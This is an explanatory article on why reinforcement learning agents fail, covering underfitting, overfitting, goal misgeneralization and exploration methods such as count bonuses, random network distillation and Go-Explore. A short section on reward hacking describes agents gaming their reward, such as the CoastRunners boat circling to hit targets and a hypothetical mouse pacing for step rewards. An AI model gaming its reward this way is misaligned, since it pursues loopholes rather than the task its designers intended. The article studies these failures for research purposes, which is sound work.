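# Underfitting, overfitting and goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning agents

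## How an agent is trained and tested, and three ways it can fail

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. The method has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go, and developers also use it to teach language models mathematics and coding. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning research, describes both uses.

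A trained agent can fail in three different ways. In underfitting, it performs poorly even in the situations it trained on. In overfitting, it performs well in those situations but poorly in new ones of the same kind. In goal misgeneralization, it acts skilfully in new situations but pursues the wrong goal, because that goal earned nearly the same reward in training. Researchers study these failures in mostly separate literatures, on exploration, generalization and AI alignment, but a single low test score could result from any of them.

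### States, actions, reward and return

An agent interacts with its environment in steps. At each step, the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. For example, a mouse might have to find cheese in a maze. The state is the layout of the walls and the positions of the mouse and cheese, the actions are moves up, down, left and right, and the mouse gets a reward when it reaches the cheese. An episode is one run from the start until the mouse reaches the cheese or time runs out. If the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the process is a Markov decision process (MDP).

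The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A policy usually assigns probabilities, so π(a|s) stands for the probability of action a in state s. What training tries to raise is the return, the total reward over an episode, with later rewards usually discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ is the next, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches a reward of 1 after 15 steps gets a return of 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps gets 0.84, so discounting favours the quicker route. With γ = 0, only the first reward would count.

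Designers can also make the reward favor speed. In the 8×8 mazes of *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a mouse receives +1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for every other step, and the episode ends after 200 steps. Without discounting, a mouse that reaches the goal in five moves would receive a total of 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.6, one that takes fifteen would receive −0.4, and one that never arrives would receive −20.

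Many algorithms also learn a value function, V(s), which estimates the return the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows its policy. A related function, Q(s, a), estimates the return after taking action a in state s. Values are useful because reward often comes late. A junction three moves from the cheese gives no reward, but it has a high value, so the agent can learn to head for it.

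In supervised learning, which is used to train image classifiers, the dataset exists before training begins. A reinforcement learning agent instead collects its own data by exploring its environment, as Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu stress in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The agent follows its current policy for a while and records the states, actions and rewards. The learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make the actions that led to high return more probable. The new policy takes the agent to somewhat different places, so the next batch of data is different too, but no batch includes data from a corridor that the mouse never enters.

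Agents therefore need exploration, which means sometimes trying actions whose results are uncertain. The simplest scheme, ε-greedy exploration, takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise follows the current policy. With ε = 0.1 and four possible moves, the mouse makes its preferred move 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time. The mouse's coverage is the share of the reachable states and actions that it has experienced in training.

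### Families of levels

A mouse trained in a single maze can learn the way to the cheese without learning to solve other mazes. Researchers who want an agent to handle new mazes train it on many levels, where a level is one instance of the environment, such as a single maze layout. The standard formal description of an environment with many levels is the contextual Markov decision process. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a Markov decision process (MDP) with an added context c. The environment draws c from a distribution p(c) at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed throughout. The context may determine the starting state, the effects of actions, the reward and what the agent sees, but the set of available actions is the same in every context. Fixing c gives one ordinary MDP, which is one level.

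In practice, c is often the random seed from which a program generates the level, but it can also be a list of meaningful features. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026) define the context for the small grid world Four Rooms as the agent's starting position, the goal's position and the positions of the doorways between rooms. The agent need not see c directly. For example, a picture of the maze from above shows the mouse everything that matters without showing the seed. The agent's task is harder in Kirk and colleagues' medical example, where each patient is a context and the patient's history reveals only part of it.

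To test an agent, researchers split the levels into a training set and a test set. They train the agent only on the training set, then measure its average return on the test set without further training. This tests zero-shot generalization, which differs from generalization within one level, where the agent meets an unfamiliar square of a familiar maze.

Whether training on more levels helps depends on how researchers choose the test levels. They can draw both sets from the same distribution, so that the test mazes are new but of the same kind as the training mazes, or they can change the distribution. Kirk and colleagues' standard example of a changed distribution is a robot that trains in simulation and then has to work in the real world. When the distribution stays the same, training on more levels helps because a larger sample resembles the whole distribution more closely. More levels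 from the training distribution may not help at all when the test distribution is different. For example, if the cheese lies in the upper right corner of every training maze, even a million such mazes contain no evidence on whether the reward is for reaching the cheese or the corner.

### The mouse fails in three ways

Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran this maze experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). During training, each maze was newly generated, but the cheese was always in the upper right corner. During testing, they put the cheese in random places, and the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. The intended goal was to reach the cheese. Going to the corner is a proxy goal, a different goal that earned the same reward in training.

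The same mouse could have failed in other ways, such as underfitting, where it performs poorly even in the mazes it practised in. Suppose the cheese is far from the start and the mouse mostly stays near its starting square early in training. It hardly ever finds the cheese, so its data contain almost no reward to learn from, and it still performs poorly after a long training run.

If the designer supplies only a small fixed set of mazes, a large neural network can learn the right turns for each one separately, without learning how to find a way through a maze. In a new maze, the mouse then tries to turn where there is a wall, even though the cheese is in the corner as always. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this failure with a policy that has memorised the path from start to goal and behaves randomly on every other square.

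The table below gives invented numbers for such mice, with a random policy and a successful mouse for comparison. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. There are no other rewards or penalties, and no discounting, so the average return is the share of mazes in which the mouse gets the cheese before time runs out.

| Policy (invented numbers) | Return, training mazes | Return, new mazes, cheese in corner | Return, new mazes, cheese elsewhere | Reaches corner when cheese is elsewhere |
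| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random moves | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 10% |
| Underfitting | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 18% |
| Overfitting | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 22% |
| Goal misgeneralization | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 76% |
| Intended behaviour | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 4% |

Real agents don't fit these rows neatly. A mouse may solve most new mazes, get lost in some, and lean towards the corner without always going there. Still, the pure cases need different fixes. The underfitting mouse needs better exploration or a better learning algorithm. The overfitting mouse needs more mazes, or some other pressure against memorising. The mouse that heads for the corner needs mazes where the cheese is somewhere else. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call these distinguishing levels, because a policy that pursues the proxy goal can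 score worse there on the intended one. A designer who trains the overfitting mouse on ten thousand more mazes, all with the cheese in the corner, may well produce a mouse that heads for the corner instead of the cheese.

### Why neither the gap nor the test return is enough

Researchers usually measure generalization by the generalization gap, which is the average return on the training levels minus the average return on the test levels. When the test levels are new mazes with the cheese in the corner, the overfitting mouse has a gap of 0.67, and this is the kind of failure the gap is meant to detect. But the underfitting mouse has a gap of 0.01 and the random policy has a gap of 0, so by this measure alone they would be the best generalizers in the table. Jiang and colleagues make this point about random policies and conclude that the gap means little without good training performance.

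The gap can also mislead when the two sets of levels are not equally hard. Suppose that, under the reward scheme with a penalty of 0.1 per step, the cheese is five moves away in every training maze and fifteen moves away in every test maze. A mouse that always takes the shortest path would collect 0.6 in training and −0.4 in testing, a gap of 1.0 without a single mistake. Easier test levels would shrink the gap and could hide a real loss of skill. One correction is to measure regret, which is the best achievable return on a level minus the policy's return on that level. The faultless mouse has zero regret in both sets. The best achievable return is easy to compute in a toy maze, but in most environments that people care about it is unknown, and researchers have to estimate it.

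Kirk and colleagues recommend judging algorithms by test return first and reporting the gap between training and test return alongside it. When one algorithm has a higher test return but a much larger gap than another, they can see a reason to prefer the one with the smaller gap in an unfamiliar setting, since its performance there is less likely to differ much from what its developers saw in training.

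That advice works for telling good generalization from bad, but it does not identify the kind of failure. With the cheese moved, the overfitting mouse and the misgeneralizing mouse, which heads for the corner, both score 0.20 in the table, with the same gap of 0.77. New mazes with the cheese in the corner separate the two, since the overfitting mouse scores 0.30 and the misgeneralizing mouse 0.95, but there the misgeneralizing mouse scores the same as the mouse that goes for the cheese. To identify the failure, a researcher needs both kinds of test level and a record of where the mouse went.

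That record also needs a baseline, because a mouse on its way to the corner will sometimes run into the cheese by accident, and a lost mouse will sometimes end up in the corner. Langosco and colleagues dealt with both problems in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to collect a coin. They counted runs in which the agent died or got stuck separately from runs in which it reached the end of the level without the coin, and they worked out how often an agent would touch the coin if it could not see it.

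An agent's behaviour can clearly show whether it is incompetent or pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and trained beside an expert bot that visited them correctly. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still steered competently around obstacles, but it followed the bot and incurred repeated penalties. An agent that keeps its skills can do more damage than one that loses them, since following the wrong bot earned a clearly negative total, while acting randomly or doing nothing would usually have earned 0 or 1.

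### How this differs from reward hacking

So far, the reward has been correct. Reward hacking occurs when the reward or the training environment has a loophole. Dharna and colleagues define it as the agent finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. Their best-known case is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which the agent earned points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race but scored 20% more than human players on average.

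Suppose the designer wants the mouse to learn faster and adds a reward of 0.1 for every step towards the cheese, but forgets to subtract anything for steps away from it. Walking ten steps to the cheese would earn 1 for the steps and 1 for the cheese. Pacing back and forth between two squares for 200 steps would earn 10, because half of those steps are towards the cheese. A mouse that learns to pace has correctly learned the reward the designer wrote.

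Scoring the behaviour with the training reward is a practical way to tell these two failures apart. The pacing mouse scores very well in its own training mazes. The mouse that walks past the cheese to an empty corner scores badly, because the reward function still gives reward only for cheese. Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction. The pacing mouse needs a new reward, but the other mouse's reward of 1 for cheese was already correct, so rewriting it would not fix the problem.

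The two problems can produce the same behaviour. A designer who had seen only mazes with the cheese in the corner might have specified a reward of 1 for reaching the corner. A mouse trained on that reward would also walk past cheese placed elsewhere, but it would receive the full reward for doing so. Both problems can also occur in one project. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong in these unusual cases. Adding mazes with the cheese moved therefore helps only if the reward in those mazes is right.

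## How poor exploration leaves an agent weak on its own training levels

An underfitting mouse can keep performing poorly in its training mazes however long it trains, because it learns only from the data its own policy collects. If no episode in a batch ends at the cheese, the mouse can't learn from that batch which route through the maze is right.

The update rules show this exactly. A policy-gradient algorithm, which adjusts the policy's parameters directly, changes them after each action in proportion to

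G × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here G is the return that followed the action, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of change that makes the action more probable. If the only reward is 1 for cheese and the mouse never gets there, G is always 0 and the policy doesn't change. An algorithm that learns Q-values moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. If all values start at 0 and every reward is 0, they stay at 0. With either method, more episodes help only if the mouse happens to reach the cheese in one of them.

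An agent can also get stuck on rewards it has already found. In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent steers a submarine that earns points underwater but has to surface for air. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) reports that an ε-greedy agent with ε around 0.05 never surfaced and then dived again while exploring. In *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst trained five agents on the game that differed only in their random seed. Three reached best scores of about 2,575 and two reached more than 11,000. This split fits their observation that some agents settled into a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, and never discovered parts of the game. When they raised the exploration rate in one such run, the agent escaped the local optimum.

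### Twenty correct choices in a row

Suppose an agent must make 20 left-or-right choices and gets a reward of 1 only if all of them are correct. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or once in 1,048,576 episodes on average. With 50 choices, the average wait is more than a quadrillion episodes.

A small penalty makes the problem much worse. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a boat on an N × N grid. The boat starts in the top left corner, and at each step it moves down one row and either left or right. It reaches a chest at the bottom right only if it moves right on all N steps. Each right move along that path carries a penalty of 0.01/N, while left moves carry none. If N = 20 and the chest holds treasure worth 1, the penalty is 0.0005 per correct step and 0.01 for the whole trip, so the best policy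 earns 0.99.

An agent that still acts at random earns 0 if it first goes left, since the boat can then no longer reach the chest. If it first goes right, it loses 0.0005 immediately and, on average, about another 0.0005 from the correct moves that happen to follow before its first mistake. It also has a 1 in 524,288 chance of reaching the chest, which adds about 0.000002 to its expected reward. The expected reward for going right is therefore about −0.001, so even an agent that knew these averages exactly would learn to go left. A real agent estimates them from a few thousand episodes, probably none of which reached the chest, so it sees only the penalties. It settles on going left every time, for a total reward of 0.

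After that, discovery becomes less likely than it was before training. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 and two actions makes the move it considers worse 5% of the time. The chance of 20 such moves in a row is 0.05²⁰, about one in 10²⁶.

### Dithering and deep exploration

Osband and colleagues use "dithering" for methods, such as ε-greedy, that add randomness to each action regardless of what the agent still has to learn. Such an agent keeps trying actions that have already proved bad. It also picks each random move independently, so one random step towards a reward doesn't make another more likely.

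A more careful agent could try an action only when the immediate result would teach it something. Osband and colleagues call this myopic exploration, and it fails in the chain too. Once the agent has learned what the two buttons do in the first square, pressing "right" there again brings a penalty of 0.0005 and teaches it nothing new at that step. An agent that uses deep exploration also considers what it could learn later. It would go right because that leads to the next square, and eventually to a chest it has never opened.

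In the full version of their example, the chest is equally likely to hold treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1. The agent must also learn which button moves it right in each square. The learning times below follow from their analysis with N = 20.

| Method | What the agent does | Expected episodes to learn the best policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pure exploitation | Follows its best current estimate | May never learn it |
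| Myopic exploration | Pays only for immediate information | May never learn it |
| Dithering | Adds random moves to its best estimate | On the order of 2²⁰, or far more if it has learned to prefer left |
| Optimism | Assumes treasure until it sees the chest | At most 20 |
| Randomized values | Guesses treasure or bomb before each episode | Within 40 |
| Best possible | Goes right whenever it knows how | 10.5 |

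Many agents still use dithering because it is simple and many tasks are easier to explore than the chain. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) notes that in many Atari games small rewards always mark part of the best policy, so an agent can get from one reward to the next through small random variations in its actions. Q-learning with continued random exploration is also guaranteed to find the best values eventually, but the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states.

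In *The many faces of optimism*, Szita and Lőrincz (2008) compared exploration methods in a 50 × 50 maze with a reward of 1,000 in the far corner and 500 in two other corners, running each method 20 times. With ε-greedy exploration, no run learned a policy within 5% of the best at ε = 0.2, and only four did at ε = 0.4. All 20 runs succeeded with a bonus for rarely visited places, after about 24,000 steps, and with their own optimistic method, after about 19,000.

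### Optimism, confidence bounds and counts

The simplest form of optimism is to start all value estimates too high. If the largest possible reward per step is R, no policy can earn more than R/(1 − γ), so the designer sets every Q(s, a) to at least that bound. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 100. Trying an action lowers its estimate towards the true value, so the agent moves on to actions whose estimates are still high. If the starting values are far too high, the agent spends a long time correcting them.

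An upper confidence bound ties the optimism to the amount of evidence. In one common form, the agent chooses the action with the highest

Q̂(s, a) + β/√N(s, a)

where Q̂ is the current estimate, N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, and β sets the strength of the bonus. The square root appears because the error of an average shrinks in that way. Take β = 1. An action with an estimate of 0.5 after 100 tries scores 0.6, and an action with an estimate of 0.3 after four tries scores 0.8, so the agent tries the less familiar one. If its estimate is still 0.3 after 25 tries, its score has fallen to 0.5 and the agent goes back to the other.

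Used only at the moment of choice, this rule is myopic. In the chain, the agent has soon tried "right" in the first square many times, and the bonus there fades although the chest is still unopened. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, build on an earlier method that puts the bonus inside the value equation:

V(s) = max over a of [R̂(s, a) + γ E V(s′) + β/√N(s, a)]

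R̂ is the average reward so far, and E V(s′) is the expected value of the next state. An untried action in the twentieth square now raises the value of the nineteenth, which raises the value of the eighteenth, and so on back to the start. If the bonus is large enough to outweigh the step costs, the agent heads for the chest.

Counting works in a small grid, but in a video game the agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice, so nearly every count is 0 or 1. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They trained a model that assigns a probability to each screen, and compared its probability for a screen before one more sighting, ρ, with its probability afterwards, ρ′. The pseudo-count is

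N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If the probability doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, the pseudo-count is about 1, as if the screen had hardly appeared before. If it rises only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is about 99. Because the model generalizes, a new screen that resembles familiar ones also gets a high pseudo-count.

*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a different method to estimate how often the agent has visited a state. On each visit, the algorithm flips a fair coin that gives +1 or −1, and a network learns to predict the average flip for that state. The squared average of n flips has an expected value of 1/n, so the square of the network's output estimates one over the visit count.

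### Prediction error as a sign of novelty

A neural network usually predicts better on inputs like those it has trained on, so its error can also serve as a bonus. The obvious thing to predict is the next screen, given the current screen and the action. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, chose an odder target. They fixed a network f with random weights that never change, and trained another network f̂ to imitate its output on the screens the agent visits. The bonus for a screen x is

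i(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The output of f has no meaning in itself, but f̂ can match it well only on screens similar to ones it has seen, so a large error indicates a new kind of screen. "Exploration by Random Network Distillation" tested this idea on images of handwritten digits. The error on unseen images of a digit fell as the training data included more examples of that digit.

The agent then maximizes the game's reward plus the bonus. The bonus shrinks as the agent becomes familiar with a place, so the total reward keeps changing during training.

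### Random value functions and entropy bonuses

Osband and colleagues' own remedy adds no bonus. It follows Thompson sampling, an old idea for gambling problems: draw one guess about the world at random from those that fit the evidence, then act as if it were true. To draw a guess, the agent adds random noise z to each reward in its memory and fits a value function to the altered data. The fitted parameters θ minimize

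Σ (r + z + max Q′(s′, a′) − Q_θ(s, a))² + (v/λ)‖θ̂ − θ‖²

Q′ is the value function from the previous round of fitting, and z has mean 0 and variance v. The last term pulls θ towards a random starting guess θ̂, drawn with variance λ. If the agent has tried an action n times, the noise in its average reward has variance v/n. With v = 1, the noise typically shifts the estimate by 1 after one try and by 0.1 after a hundred. The estimates for familiar actions therefore barely change between draws, while unfamiliar actions sometimes get very high estimates.

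The agent follows one draw for a whole episode. In the chain, if the draw overrates the chest, "right" looks good in all 20 squares at once, whereas an ε-greedy agent would need to choose "right" by chance 20 separate times. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* adapted the idea to neural networks by training ten value estimates side by side. Across 49 Atari games, its agents reached human-level scores 30% faster on average than the ε-greedy baseline, though their peak scores were about the same.

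Policy-gradient algorithms mostly use an entropy bonus instead. The agent receives

r + τH, where H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

H is the policy's entropy in the current state, the sum runs over the actions, and τ is a weight. With four possible moves, H is 1.39 if the mouse chooses evenly, about 0.35 if it makes one move 92.5% of the time and the other three equally often, and 0 if it always makes the same move. The bonus keeps the policy from becoming certain too early, a problem that also affects language models.

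An entropy bonus can help even when no data are missing. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) used a 5 × 5 grid with a larger reward in one corner and a smaller one in another. They computed the gradient exactly from the grid's rules, without sampling episodes. About 25% of random starting policies still ended at the smaller reward, but none did when they added an entropy bonus and reduced it during training. They attribute the improvement to a smoother objective, in which a path of steady improvement can connect the poor policy to the good one. But an entropy bonus doesn't guide the agent toward the reward. In the 20-step chain, it can at best keep the choices even, which leaves the odds at one in 2²⁰.

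### Returning to saved states

All of these methods start each episode at the beginning, and *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) argues that this is a large part of the problem. The paper describes two failures. In detachment, the algorithm loses track of a promising area. For example, the bonuses on the way to an unexplored corridor may fade before the agent has explored it, leaving nothing to lead the agent back. In derailment, random exploratory moves prevent the agent from getting back to the place it should explore from. If each move has a 5% chance of going wrong, an agent returns to a place 18 moves away about 40% of the time, and to one 100 moves away 0.6% of the time.

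Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the places it has reached and how it got there. It repeats four steps:

1. Choose a saved state, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return to it without exploring on the way, usually by restoring a saved copy of the simulator.
3. Explore from there, which in the Atari experiments meant 100 random actions.
4. Add any new places to the archive, and replace an old route if the new one is shorter or scores higher.

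To keep the archive small, the algorithm groups similar states into cells. In Atari, it shrinks each screen to a coarse grey image and treats screens with the same image as one cell. In the 20-step chain, an algorithm that always returned to the furthest square would need about 40 tries to reach the end, since each random move is correct half the time. The step costs would not stop it from moving forward, because it does not use a value function to explore.

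This search produces a list of actions, which may fail if anything in the game changes. So Ecoffet and colleagues use the best routes as demonstrations and train an ordinary policy to reproduce and improve on them while the game randomly repeats some of the agent's actions.

A simulated robot arm allowed a cleaner comparison than Atari because Go-Explore and the agent with a count bonus used the same cells. The arm had to put an object on a given shelf and got no reward for anything less. Neither PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, nor the count-bonus agent found any reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used. The count-bonus agent failed because it never learned to grasp the object reliably. After the second stage of training, Go-Explore's policies succeeded in 99% of trials.

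### Montezuma's Revenge

For several years, researchers tested exploration methods mainly on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game set in a building full of traps. The first level has 24 rooms, and even a perfect player has to take hundreds of steps between some rewards. Most agents before 2016 scored close to zero, while an average human scores 4,753.

| Year | Method | Score | How far it got |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
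| 2016 | Pseudo-counts (Bellemare and colleagues) | 6,600 in the best run | 15 rooms |
| 2018 | Random network distillation (Burda and colleagues) | 8,152 on average | Often 22 of the 24 rooms, occasionally the whole first level |
| 2020 | Go-Explore with coarse images (Ecoffet and colleagues) | 43,791 on average | – |
| 2020 | Go-Explore with knowledge of the game (Ecoffet and colleagues) | 1,731,645 on average | Beyond the human record of 1.2 million |

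Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone, with no access to the score, and these agents consistently found more than half of the rooms. The method did worse at the end of the first level, which is behind two locked doors. The level has six doors and four keys, and each key works once, so the agent has to leave two easier doors shut even though opening them would earn points immediately. The bonus was too small to make up for those points, and agents found the solution only rarely and by chance.

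The first report, *Go-Explore* (2019), already reported average scores of 43,763 without knowledge of the game and 666,474 with it. This knowledge was the room number, the agent's position, the current level and the keys it held, which the program read from the screen and used to define cells. In the 2020 version, it made the score about 40 times higher, so much of the record came from people telling the algorithm which differences between screens matter. The algorithm also benefited from restoring the simulator, which a robot in a real kitchen could not do. Ecoffet and colleagues tested how much depended on this by instead training a policy to walk back to saved cells. With knowledge of the game, that version averaged 97,728, far below the record but still about 20 times the human average.

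### When exploration costs too much or distracts the agent

Random moves lower an agent's success rate once it knows what to do. An agent that has solved the 20-step chain but still makes a wrong move on 5% of steps reaches the chest in only 36% of episodes. The usual fix is to reduce ε during training, which works if the agent finds the reward before ε gets small.

Exploration bonuses can also lower an agent's score. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, added several bonuses to the same learning algorithm and trained every agent for 200 million frames. In Montezuma's Revenge, the bonuses clearly beat ε-greedy, but newer ones did no better than the pseudo-counts of 2016. In five of six hard exploration games, ε-greedy did about as well as the bonuses. Pseudo-counts lowered the score in all but one of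 the easier games, where the prediction-error bonuses at best matched ε-greedy. Ali Taïga and colleagues suspect that much of the earlier progress came from better learning algorithms more than from better exploration.

Their test put random network distillation at a disadvantage, because it used fewer frames than the almost 2 billion Burda and colleagues had trained for and left out extra techniques they had used. It also measured performance only on the games the agents trained on, so it doesn't show whether a bonus helps on new levels. Still, it is good evidence against adding a bonus by default, particularly on a modest training budget.

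Mixing the exploration bonus with the task reward causes part of the harm. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that a single value function still reflects a bonus after the place has stopped being new, and that changing the bonus's weight affects only future rewards. Szita and Lőrincz avoid this by learning two value functions, one for the task and one for the bonus, and adding them when choosing an action. They note that the designer can then switch exploration off at once by setting the weight of the bonus function to zero. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, use a constraint to balance the two rewards.

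Noise is a harder problem, because an agent that earns a bonus for failing to predict the next screen can earn it endlessly by watching a television showing static. Burda and colleagues saw a version of this "noisy TV" problem in Montezuma's Revenge. Their game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so near a doorway the agent could not predict which room it would be in next. An agent given a bonus for these prediction errors ended up going back and forth between two rooms and averaged 400 points, while PPO without any bonus averaged 2,497.

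Random network distillation avoids this trap because the fixed network always gives the same output for the same screen, but agents trained with it can still get distracted in other ways. Once Burda and colleagues' agents had collected the rewards they knew how to get, they often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because they had rarely experienced such dangerous moments.

Another reply is to reward improvement in prediction rather than error. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, train one network to predict the next screen and another to predict how large the error would have been before the latest update. The bonus is

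predicted earlier error − current error

with both errors on a logarithmic scale. For static, the two are about equal however long the agent watches, so the bonus is about zero. For a door whose workings the agent is starting to learn, the current error is smaller and the bonus is positive. In their noisy 3D maze, agents with this bonus explored more states than agents with earlier bonuses, and they also earned more reward in Atari games. Hou and colleagues prove that the bonus tracks information gain, the amount that new data change the agent's beliefs, but the proof assumes a simple kind of noise, and they describe robust exploration around noise as an open problem.

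*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that the conflict is not limited to badly trained predictors. In its example, a machine has an alarm that may ring once after an unknown delay or may never ring. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. Play keeps a display of random digits and colours running, and the agent already knows the odds of each. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then switches the display off. Inspection is more informative, since the agent could still simulate everything the display would have shown. But over any period of at least 64 steps, a count bonus favours play because the display keeps producing varied symbols. Bonuses for surprising observations and for influence over what comes next also favour play, the latter because the agent's buttons affect the digits.

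These results concern agents that maximize the bonus perfectly and receive no task reward, so they show that better training cannot fix a bonus that rewards the wrong thing, but not that a practical agent would choose play. Viteri and colleagues find that total information gain, without discounting, always favours the more informative policy when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each some probability. Some other ways of scoring information gain do not always favour that policy. Bellemare and colleagues say that information gain is often impractical to compute for a complex model. They approximate it by how much the log-probability the model assigns to a screen rises after the model sees that screen once more.

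## Telling an exploration failure from a learning failure

A mouse that rarely reaches the cheese in its training mazes may never have found a good route, or it may have found good routes many times and failed to learn them. Better exploration would help in the first case. In the second, it would mostly produce more good episodes that the mouse doesn't learn from, so the designer should work on the learning algorithm instead. The average return is low in both cases, so it can't show which problem the agent has.

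*Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) separates exploration failures from learning failures by comparing the learned policy with the best episodes the same agent produced during training. A large difference suggests that the agent found good behaviour but didn't learn it. A small difference suggests that the agent learned about as much as its data allowed and needs better data.

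### Measuring a policy against its own best episodes

The estimator is a subtraction:

V̂* − V_θ

V_θ is the average return of the learned policy, and V̂* is the return of the best experience. Berseth calculates V̂* in three ways:

- the return of the single best episode
- the average return of the best 5% of all episodes in training
- the average return of the best 5% of recent episodes

The single best episode suits a deterministic environment, where repeating the same actions gives the same result. Berseth added the averages for environments with random events. The recent average is also fairer, because an algorithm can't learn from episodes it has discarded.

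To compare games that score differently, Berseth divides by the distance between V̂* and V₀, the return of the starting policy:

(V̂* − V_θ)/(V̂* − V₀)

The result is 0 if the policy matches its best episodes and 1 if it is no better than at the start. Averaging this result over games gives one number for an algorithm.

Suppose two agents each play 100 episodes of the same game. Agent A's five best returns are 95, 85, 80, 75 and 65, which average 80. Agent B's five best returns average 32.

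| (Invented numbers) | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting policy | 5 | 5 |
| Learned policy | 30 | 30 |
| Best 5% of episodes | 80 | 32 |
| Difference | 50 | 2 |
| Normalized difference | 0.67 | 0.07 |

The two agents have equal returns. But A has produced episodes with 2.7 times its policy's return, while B has seen hardly anything better than its current policy achieves. Berseth considers an agent like B the better learner because it would probably score higher with A's data.

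### How much good experience DQN and PPO wasted

Berseth tested PPO and DQN, which learns Q-values with a neural network, using four random seeds. The environments included Atari games, simplified versions called MinAtar, the survival game Craftax and simulated walking robots. The best experience was two to three times better than the learned policy. On Atari-5, five games chosen to represent the full Atari benchmark, both algorithms reached a little over 30% of the performance of their best experience, a normalized difference of about 0.68.

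On Atari-5, the best recent episodes were about as good as the best ever, so the agent was still producing good episodes. Berseth would expect DQN to learn from them, since they are still in its replay buffer, the store of past steps it trains on. Longer training did not shrink the difference either.

The difference varied a lot between tasks. It was small on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that standard algorithms already handle well. It was large on Montezuma's Revenge, where the policy usually scored near zero although its best 5% of episodes were much better. So even on the game that researchers used as their main test of exploration, finding reward was only part of the problem.

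DQN's random moves during training account for some of the difference, because they lower its average return without affecting what it has learned. When Berseth switched them off in MinAtar Breakout, the policy's return came close to that of its best 5% of episodes. A fair comparison should therefore use the policy's return without these moves. Berseth made that comparison in a deterministic version of MinAtar Space Invaders, and the best episode still scored far higher than the policy. This is the cleanest evidence of a learning failure, because chance in the game can't explain the difference when replaying the same actions gives the same score.

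### Adding a bonus or a larger network

Berseth then added random network distillation, the prediction-error bonus described earlier, to see whether better exploration would close the gap. Returns rose, but the best episodes improved more than the policy did, so the gap grew. Berseth reads this as a sign that better exploration makes the learning problem worse.

Another possible explanation for a low score is that an agent with an exploration bonus is passing up points it knows how to score in order to visit new places. Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in *Offline Retraining for Online RL* that the bonus did not fade to zero in the two tasks where they tracked it, and in one of them it rose during training. They let one policy explore with the bonus, then trained a second policy from scratch on all the collected data, using only the task reward. On two simulated robots that got a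 reward only for reaching a goal, the exploring policy succeeded 27.5% of the time and the retrained one 73%. Without a bonus, the same algorithm never succeeded.

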